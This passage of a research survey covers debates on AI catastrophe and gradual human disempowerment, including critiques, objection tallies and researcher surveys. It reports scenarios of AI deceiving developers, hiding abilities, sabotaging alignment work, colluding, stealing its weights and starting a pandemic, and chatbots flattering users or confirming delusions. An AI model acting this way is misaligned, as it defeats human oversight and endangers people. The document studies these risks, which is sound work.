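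In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies pay people to work, and people spend their wages on things like coffee, which gives other companies a reason to grow, ship and sell it. If AI does the work, people no longer earn wages to buy the coffee. A firm that insists on human managers will lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

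Culture depends on people in a different way: an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. If AI systems can write, spread and select ideas, an idea could flourish while its human followers did badly. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

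States need people to pay taxes, staff offices, obey most laws voluntarily and serve in the army. A state that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, has less need to listen to its citizens. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 90 from taxes on income and spending and 10 from oil. If a tenth of the population stops working in protest, the government loses 9 units. If meeting the protesters' demands would cost 4 units, it is cheaper to give in. If 90 units came from oil and 10 from taxes, the same protest would cost only 1 unit, and it would be cheaper to ignore it.

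AI profits could fund a government the way oil does. Even a dictator with plenty of oil needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. AI could remove that restraint, because an automated security force would do neither. It could also detect protests before they grew.

*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison and urges governments to pass a "token tax" on AI while they still have reasons to care about their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the state has spent heavily from its oil money on citizens while giving them little political say. The better lesson from rentier states is that people can lose influence without becoming poor. Norway, which was already a democracy with a broad tax base when it found oil, suggests that the order of events matters too.

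Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples of North America, who in some ways have more means than ever to make and share their art but are marginal in the states where they live. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, and humanity might die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

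The paper argues that the three systems cannot be relied on to keep one another in check, because their influence on each other can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. Attempts to help can also move the problem from one system to another. If a government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people depend more on the government just as it comes to depend less on them.

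### Which of the five claims remain

This view needs much less than the argument for sudden catastrophe does.

| Claim | In *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|
| Speed | Dropped: many small improvements are enough |
| Concentration | Dropped: competition among many AIs and institutions drives the process |
| Goals | Mostly dropped: AIs may follow instructions while institutions stop serving people |
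| Overpowering | Kept in a weaker form: people cannot take their influence back, but no AI has to attack them |
| Single try | Kept in part: the final loss is permanent, but many smaller failures come before it |

Christiano's two stories also don't rely on speed or concentration, but they keep a version of the goals claim. Most critics of the 2025 paper think its argument needs a version of that claim too. In their view, if AI does what people want, at least some people will use it to stay in charge.

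### Owning the machines, or taxing them

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on LessWrong in August 2025, grants that people would stop earning wages but objects that humans would, by default, still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AIs do earn wages, they are so easy to copy that competition could push their pay down to what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than half and give the money to people. To keep people from depending permanently on such payments, the critic suggests that the state give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. Without such measures, the critic expects wealth to become concentrated among very few people.

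Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied in the comments that he doubted people could hold on to a fixed share of an economy that was changing beyond recognition. The paper mentions the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property and taxation also depend on a state to enforce them. And income can belong to someone in name only. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, collects taxes for a king who has almost no say in spending them.

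The critic asked why the state would matter more than it does now, when property already depends on it completely. Another defender of the paper replied that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve, and that AI would put nearly everyone in the pensioner's position.

They also disagreed about whether AIs would accumulate wealth. The defender pointed out that some companies, which also face competition, still earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage. A small difference in growth would be enough for AIs to catch up with people. Suppose people own 99 per cent of everything and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody own 1 per cent. If people's wealth grows by 20 per cent a year after living expenses, and the organisations' wealth grows by 30 per cent, the organisations catch up in about 57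 years. But this assumes that the organisations can keep what they earn. The critic saw no competitive pressure to let them, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible without checking in, and still own the proceeds.

Soon after the paper came out, Kulveit described a pattern in the conversations he had had about it over a year and a half. When he explained that people might lose their economic power, the other person would say that the state would redistribute income. When he explained why the state might stop caring, they would say that culture and democratic institutions would prevent that. When he came to culture, they would again propose an economic or political solution. He called this a shell game, because the hard part of the problem was always under a different shell. He found each answer reasonable on its own, but thought that together they left out the common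 cause, which is that all three systems would depend less on people.

This is a fair complaint about anyone who takes the state's good behaviour for granted, but it does not show that all three systems will fail. The critic wondered why economies, states and cultures that start out serving people would not help keep one another that way. Rich citizens can fund honest media, informed voters can protect property, and a responsive state can limit what companies do. The interaction between the systems could therefore make things better or worse, and the paper's case depends on showing that the declining need for people is strong enough to decide which.

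### Whether an aligned AI would warn its user

A commenter on the paper doubted that any of this could happen if developers could cheaply align each AI with its user. The commenter argued that people don't want to lose everything, so they would ask their AIs what was coming and what to do about it. The commenter applied this to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and found it hard to see how they could gradually lose power without noticing if they had truthful superintelligent assistants.

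Kulveit answered by asking whose AI it would be. Individuals are unlikely to have a superintelligence that represents them personally. A company or a government will have built it, after years of weaker AI changing that institution's goals. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. The critic objected that officials could foresee the first outcome and change the AI's instructions, and that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

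Kulveit used the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty, as the government still does a great deal in the monarch's name. Another commenter replied that kings did not lose power gradually. Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to these kings. If AI followed that pattern, it would take over some countries violently and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's fears than to Kulveit's. This history weakens the analogy, but it doesn't rule out a gradual loss of power in other cases.

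The same commenter thought persuasion had also played a part. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to its privileges, because no royalist was as witty. AI writers could similarly persuade people to hand over power. But wit would no longer be scarce, so if pro-human groups paid for only 1 per cent of AI-written material, theirs might be about as entertaining as the other 99 per cent, and people might prefer it. Kulveit's general point about culture is harder to answer. What people watch and read helps to form their preferences, which economists usually take as given, so whoever produces most of that material has some control over demand as well as supply.

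People also often ignore good advice. Leaders appoint flatterers, and many people would rather not have their beliefs questioned. As one LessWrong commenter noted, an AI that respects that wish is doing what its user wants, even if this ends badly for the user. Developers could build an AI that tries to make its users wiser whether they like it or not, but it would then be steering them. The objection therefore works much better for an AI aligned with its user's long-term interests than for one aligned with their present wishes.

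The critic thought the paper's argument was most distinctive for AI that neither seeks power nor fully serves people, but said this state might not last. Millions of AIs thinking a hundred times faster than humans could spend years on alignment research. They would either largely solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. A defender replied that a solution might exist and go unused, because competitors will choose unsafe AI if safe AI costs much more or performs much worse.

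The critic and Kulveit and colleagues also have different values, so they could agree on every prediction about a world run by AI and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. The critic thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions in human hands when a well-aligned AI would make them better, just as it would be to leave big decisions to a ten-year-old. Kulveit and colleagues think it is bad in itself for humans to lose influence, even if their quality of life does not fall.

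### Competition and resistance

The paper's argument depends largely on competition, because institutions that refuse to replace people with AI fall behind those that do. The critic doubts that this pressure would be strong enough to remove everyone from power. Governments can regulate companies, and only a few states and firms lead in AI. Those few would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could reward cooperation and punish cheating. In the worst case, the critic argues, human leaders could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed, then claim the winnings.

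A defender of the paper could easily imagine leaders losing control even so. Someone might knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Everyone who takes such a deal gains an advantage now, which puts pressure on others who had planned further ahead. Cooperation also creates a surplus with no obviously right way to divide it.

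*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also contains the most detailed scenario in the exchange, because the critic tried to make the best case for the other side. About 20 leading companies and several blocs of countries compete. The AIs they use don't seek power, but put more than 99 per cent of their effort into ends of no value to people. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind, and ideologies spread that make the situation seem acceptable. Countries fail to agree on a joint project because they won't let each other's AIs inspect their training data and code. This refusal contradicts the assumption in *AGI Ruin* that superintelligences can trust one another because they read one another's code.

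The critic found this story more convincing than expected, but still guessed that humans losing all power even with alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on the paper put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power with the loss of democracy, at around 40 per cent, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at 10 per cent. These guesses are closer than they look because the 40 per cent includes rule by a few humans, which the critic also considers a serious danger.

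In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives a sociologist's version of the objection. In the scenarios of Kulveit's group and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organise. They might do so early, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Movements for and against AI could reverse the trend in some countries, or cause serious conflict before AI is very advanced.

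The paper argues that automated policing could suppress resistance and that countries which held back would lose ground to the rest. But it does not estimate how strong resistance would be, and Jedlička is right that this could change the outcome. Resistance could also make the outcome less gradual, which would not necessarily be safer.

### Vague, or old?

Several readers wanted a story in which each step seemed plausible. One asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. One of the paper's authors replied that they could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of the reader's assumptions failed completely, and that they expected things to start going wrong with legal rights for AI. Another defender compared the argument to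 predicting that a chess master will win without being able to say how. The comparison is weak because a chess master is trying to win, while the paper's argument is supposed to work without an opponent, so its steps need more explanation.

Other readers found nothing new in the paper, which itself lists many predecessors. In 2002 Nick Bostrom wrote of a future in which evolution slowly erodes what people value. Alexander imagined automated companies that trade only with one another, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a similar "production web". In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040.

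Kulveit complained that people often treated his argument as a retelling of Christiano's. The main difference is that Christiano's systems pursue the wrong targets, whereas the paper's could satisfy their developers. This difference can be small. When Kulveit described the alignment he had in mind as doing what the developer "wants and approves", a commenter asked whether the AIs in Christiano's story were really much less aligned than that.

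Kulveit had noticed other ways of avoiding the subject. Some people followed him through the economics, then changed the topic when he reached culture or the state. Others left the problem to future AIs. He suspected that laboratories had little reason to dwell on it, and observed that an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was specific about curing diseases but vague about what would replace the present economy. One technical researcher confirmed part of this, saying that he did not know how to refute the argument but was tempted to dismiss everything except technical alignment, because he had plenty of ideas about it. These observations may explain why the argument got less attention than its authors hoped, but they are not evidence that it is true. Kulveit admitted that he did not know what was really going on.

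### What researchers have measured so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture AI produces, and how complicated laws become. The largest study with "disempowerment" in its title, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on the paper about gradual disempowerment, and two work at Anthropic.

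The researchers defined a person as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly looked for conversations that could have these effects. The most common severe type, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other severe types were rarer. At that 0.076 per cent rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of the most common severe type.

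The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Some users had the chatbot write entire messages to a partner and sent them unchanged. Signs that harm had occurred were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had done something that went against their values, such as sending a message they regretted. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

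A Claude model did the rating. Over 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave feedback had changed.

None of this shows whether people are losing influence over the economy or the state. The study covers single conversations with one company's product, and it defines disempowerment differently from the paper. Under the study's definition, someone who lost their job and their vote but understood this and acted on their values would not count as disempowered. The study bears more directly on the hope that AI advisers will protect people. Users gave a thumbs-up to the more disempowering conversations more often than to the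 average one. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. Companies that train AI to please its users may therefore not produce the frank advisers that the critics are counting on, although flattering people about their relationships is very different from hiding that they have lost control of their country.

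*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models mathematically how such reliance could build up. At each step a person follows the AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Using the advice raises ε, and not using it lowers ε. At ε = 0.1 the AI decides one step in ten, and at 0.6 it decides six in ten, though the person can always refuse. An adviser that wanted influence could use some of its influence to make itself more useful, and so gain more. The model shows that this can happen without force, but not how fast it happens to real people. It also leaves out people who use the advice to think for themselves, such as a driver who guesses from the suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a different road.

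## Which objections are raised most often

Nobody seems to have published a count of the objections that writers in and around LessWrong raise against the argument for sudden catastrophe. Pollsters have asked AI researchers and the American public why they aren't worried, and forum members have sorted objections into types, but a list of types doesn't show which ones critics use most. The tally below comes from this report's own reading of nine critical texts.

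### A tally of nine texts

Five of the texts are Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, Grace's list of gaps, Pope's essay on evolution, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a computational physicist, and *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, which an AI researcher posted on LessWrong in 2024. The rest are Collier's review of the 2025 book and reviews of the same book by Kraus (2025), titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and a blogger who also posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Marcus's marks are based on the summary of his review in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by a defender of the book.

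The columns stand for nine objections:

- Learning: AI will improve gradually enough for people to study weaker systems and correct their mistakes.
- Goals: training need not give an AI goals that lead to catastrophe.
- Power: intelligence alone is not enough to take over the world.
- Analogies: human evolution and similar comparisons are poor guides to AI.
- Self-improvement: AI that improves AI will meet bottlenecks, or speed up too smoothly to cause a sudden jump.
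- Other AIs: other AIs, or people who use them, will keep a dangerous one in check.
- Response: governments, companies and the public will react once the danger becomes visible.
- Confidence: the danger may be real, but near certainty is unjustified.
- Distance: sufficiently powerful AI is too far off to worry about now.

| Text | Learning | Goals | Power | Analogies | Self-improvement | Other AIs | Response | Confidence | Distance |
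|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Grace | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Pope | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | |
| The physicist | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| Collier | ✓ | | | | | | | ✓ | |
| Kraus | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Marcus | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
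| The blogger | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A text gets a mark only if its author uses the point as a reason to doubt the argument. For example, the physicist suspects that AGI is decades away but doesn't use this as an objection, so the physicist's row has no mark for distance. Another reader would mark some texts differently, and the nine texts are not a random sample, so a difference of one or two marks means nothing. The safer conclusions are that doubts about goals are very common among these critics and that hardly any of them relies on AGI being far away.

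The four book reviews also differ from the other texts. All four reviewers object to the authors' confidence, but only Grace does among the other five critics. It is a natural objection to a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three of the other critics argue that self-improvement will be slow or smooth, but none of the reviewers does. Collier complains only that the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion. This difference is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's shift in emphasis from how fast AI will improve to what goals it will have.

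People can also reject the single-try claim without assuming gradual progress. Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, proposes raising an AI on artificial data about a world slightly different from the real one. There, a company might make any protein a customer orders, while real companies check orders first. If the AI tries to seize power this way, its developers learn that it is dangerous and nobody gets hurt. The plan works only if the AI can't tell that its world is false, so developers would have to give up human writing, which is most of what they now train on.

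### Is intelligence enough to take over the world?

Grace argued that people owe their power to what millions of others have discovered and built. Kraus applies the same doubt to the story of Sable, the AI in the 2025 book. Sable steals a copy of its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, then gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that people could make each step harder. Developers could guard the weights better and stop when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't interpret. Laboratories could tighten their security, and small, cheap models could check everything a stronger one writes for signs of a plot.

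The physicist's version is about what anyone can work out without doing experiments. Some conclusions don't follow from the available data, however clever the reader. For example, nobody could reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats. Other problems can be solved in principle but need impossible amounts of computing. Solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for *n* particles, using a grid with 100 points in each direction for each particle's position, takes 100^(3n) numbers. For the 14 electrons in a single silicon atom, that is 10^84 numbers, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations and check them by experiment. The physicist expects that an AI trying to build a microscopic factory out of proteins would also need a lot of trial and error, which would take time and might reveal its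 plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the online supplement to their book that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, get far more out of existing data than people do, and design its machines to work despite the remaining uncertainty. They say it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make such factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the AI would need some experiments, so the dispute is now about how many it would need and how visible they would be. The physicist's example is also weaker than it seems, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without solving those equations exactly, and a good enough approximation may be all an AI needs.

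The physicist also expects an AI to have flaws outside the work it was built for, just as the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories. A commenter answered that companies will train AI in strategy, persuasion, engineering, computer security and running large organisations, and that taking over the world is much more like running a multinational company than playing chess. Another commenter thought that no single AI would be among the best at all of these, since no human is. The first commenter pointed out that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 at nearly everything at once, which people don't do from one year to the next. They eventually agreed that one general AI might surpass every human and still lose to specialised AIs. That helps people only if the specialised AIs are on their side, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to cooperate with one another instead. Kraus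 replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale.

Marcus objects that the story of Sable depends on many unlikely events. If a plan has five steps and each works half the time, the plan succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that a superintelligence would prepare alternatives and expect some of them to fail. With ten independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27 per cent. But the plans are independent only if nobody notices the failures, and a failed attempt to start a pandemic would probably make the next one harder.

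The defender's better reply is that people will probably put AI in charge themselves, so it won't have to overcome much resistance. In that case the obstacles Kraus lists may never arise. The objection about power is much weaker against an AI that already runs a laboratory with its owner's approval than against one that has to escape from it.

The blogger applies multiplication to the whole argument. He puts the chance that people build superintelligence at 90 per cent. Given that, he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training leaves it catastrophically misaligned, a 30 per cent chance that better methods then fail too, a 40 per cent chance that no near miss leads people to shut it down, and an 80 per cent chance that it can defeat humanity:

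0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 per cent.

If both figures for alignment were 80 per cent, the result would be about 18 per cent. Multiplying shows that near certainty about extinction requires near certainty about every step, but it can't show that the risk is small, because the result depends on the estimates people choose. The blogger considers even a 2.6 per cent risk outrageous and wants the world to do far more about it.

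### How forum members classify the objections

The LessWrong post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts people who reject the worry into five groups with invented names. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence is impossible or very far away, or that something else will end civilisation first. "How-skeptics" doubt that it could take over, and "why-skeptics" doubt that it would want to. "Solvabilists" expect people to solve the problem in time. "Anthropociders" would welcome humanity's replacement.

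The taxonomy has groups for objections about distance, power and goals, but none for objections about learning, analogies or confidence, although five or six of the nine texts raise each of these three. It leaves them out because its author was looking for positions that would each refute the worry entirely. Showing that evolution is a poor guide to AI removes only one piece of evidence, and a critic who calls MIRI overconfident may still be very worried. Most of the nine critics make partial objections like these. The author adds that weaker versions of several positions can combine to lower the total risk, as they do in the blogger's calculation.

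### Objections more common outside the community

Different objections are common in the popular press. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three arguments they believe are the most popular, though they didn't count them either. The group is not neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but they set out each argument's premises so readers can check them.

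According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy, and this suits technology companies. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the boom in AI investment more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for instance over which safety measures to put first. None of the nine texts in the tally relies on this argument, perhaps because it concerns priorities and not whether AI might kill people.

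According to the argument from human frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings like carelessness, greed or malice, so it is enough to guard against those. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision about technology counts as frailty, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If only serious failings count, the claim has exceptions, because researchers who work separately might each act reasonably and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. People would also need to learn which failings matter by studying the scenarios that proponents of the argument tell them to ignore.

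According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decide not to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, refuse it weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues have some confidence in the checkpoints before superintelligence exists but little in the later ones, because a superintelligence is by definition much better than people at planning and persuasion. This reply is fair against anyone who assumes a superintelligence would obediently let people switch it off. It doesn't cover the moderately superhuman systems that Kraus has in mind, which may come first and need not be good at everything.

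The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of the checkpoints argument: people who fear a doomsday computer shouldn't build one. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice, but they disagree with Pinker about whether people will follow it without considerable alarm and an international treaty.

Members of the public give different reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31 per cent disagreed. Of these, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more, 23 per cent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said AI was not a threat yet. About 9 per cent said people would keep AI under control, and only two respondents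 mentioned that AI has no body. The statement's wording encourages the most common answer, because it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll that asked people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent for their reasons. Of these, 61 per cent said that something else would destroy civilisation first. About a third said that AI couldn't defeat humanity, and a similar share said that it wouldn't want to.

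Another objection concerns safety research. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an academic catalogue, describes people who share the worry about superintelligence but think nobody can do useful safety work until a superintelligence exists to experiment on. Supporters of the learning objection disagree, because they think people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. Like these sceptics, Yudkowsky doubts that people can learn the most important lessons from weaker systems, but he concludes that people should stop building stronger ones.

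### What AI researchers think

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to a survey of experts' reasons. Field started from 42 of the interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI researchers in 2022. He used a language model to extract the main objections and turned the nine leading ones into statements about AI. He then asked 111 researchers and engineers how far they agreed with each, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of the statements bear on the argument for catastrophe:

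| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, other academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
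| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Distance gets 42 per cent agreement in Field's survey, though only one of the nine texts relies on it. Part of the gap comes from the method, since it is easier to agree with a statement than to write an essay about it. Field also published the results in February 2025, and AI has advanced a good deal since then. About one in ten of the people he invited replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

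Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. But the correlation between familiarity with the idea and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which, when squared, means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Even that correlation may arise partly because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. When Field gave his respondents short texts to read, some of them about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed, which counts against the idea that they only lacked information.

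Gates's interviews give a better picture of how researchers reason. Of the 97 people interviewed, 58 said at some point that the argument about misaligned AI was invalid and 55 said it was valid, so at least 16 said both in one conversation. Those who rejected it often said that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch failures, that designers would choose a safer objective, or that alignment needn't be perfect. These reasons resemble the objections about learning and goals that are most common in the tally. The people who called the argument both valid and invalid may not have held firm views before someone asked. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* similarly suggests that most people in machine learning have no argued case that things will go well, but assume they will until they see overwhelming evidence against it.

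Large surveys give different impressions depending on what they ask. AI Impacts asked researchers directly about catastrophic outcomes, and about 40 per cent put the chance above one in ten. One participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because the survey did not describe how AI would cause extinction. Grace, who led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider this a concern.

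Ananya Karanam and colleagues at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any answers. She reports that the researchers' answers were very different from the warnings about extinction in the news. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about something that is already happening.

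### "Overturned" or "disputed"

There are few figures on opinion within LessWrong itself. Around 2021, a poster there wrote that applied machine-learning researchers had "later overturned" Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI that improves itself. A reader objected that many people still held the fast-takeoff view, and that "overturned" suggested a consensus when the disagreement was the same as 13 years earlier. The poster named Christiano, Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Ben Garfinkel as people who had found serious flaws in the picture, but admitted being careless and offered "rebutted and reframed in finer detail" instead. The reader preferred "disputed", which leaves open whether the original argument was wrong.

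The reader and the writer agreed on the state of opinion. The reader's impression was that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority view on LessWrong to a majority one, though not an overwhelming one, mainly because of Christiano. The only data the reader could recall came from a thread where people had entered their own predictions. The writer knew of a group that had surveyed people with permission to post on the AI Alignment Forum but had not yet published its analysis. The Metaculus forecast mentioned earlier fits the reader's impression, although it comes from a different group of people. "Disputed" was the better word because a majority had come to prefer one forecast over another, and neither had yet been tested.

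## Whether gradual progress lets people learn from failures in time

Six of the nine critics in the tally expect people to learn from weaker AI systems before any system is strong enough to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity gets only one try at the real test. Both sides' conclusions depend on who is right about this. Someone who gives up the single-try claim can still consider AI very dangerous, but has more reason to work on making the next system safe and less reason to ban it.

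### One critical try, and what comes before it

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gives as his first disagreement with *AGI Ruin* that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must align AI correctly on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study, standards for understanding networks that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He sees no reason why ordinary research methods should fail on these.

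Christiano thinks the real difference from other engineering is that nothing forces anyone to do alignment research. Companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it before it is too late. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't make the scientific problem much harder.

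Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that the important problems will stay hidden. *AGI Ruin* warns that an AI able to deceive its developers will conceal its other faults. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. In his view, solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them, while failing to solve it would kill everyone regardless of those problems. The hidden problems therefore add less to the total danger than a long list of them suggests. He also doubts that a system could conceal its abilities for long while developers kept training it to do impressive things, because training would select against any system that held back. He expects that before an AI could design molecular machinery, people would have seen another AI do something slightly less impressive.

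Yudkowsky expects that alignment will have to survive a leap from weak systems to very strong ones. Christiano knows of no foreseeable way of building AI that requires such a leap, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence grows. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection is. He thinks humans actively bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably have both traits across the whole present range of human ability. He finds it plausible that if the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it would break down only far beyond that range.

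He is still not confident that people will survive. He thinks there is a good chance that AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that there may never be a clear warning beforehand. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to the challenge at about 50%, and he lowered that estimate because of the COVID-19 pandemic. One commenter on his list found the pandemic somewhat reassuring, because governments' early responses ranged from very poor to quite competent, which showed that failure wasn't inevitable. Another replied that COVID was an easier problem than AI because masks were cheap, some countries had learned from SARS, and a virus doesn't plan against the people fighting it.

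Yudkowsky is at least as pessimistic about institutions as Christiano. Kraus recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and said humanity wouldn't "even try very hard" to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about what people could learn if they did try.

### Doubts about learning by experiment

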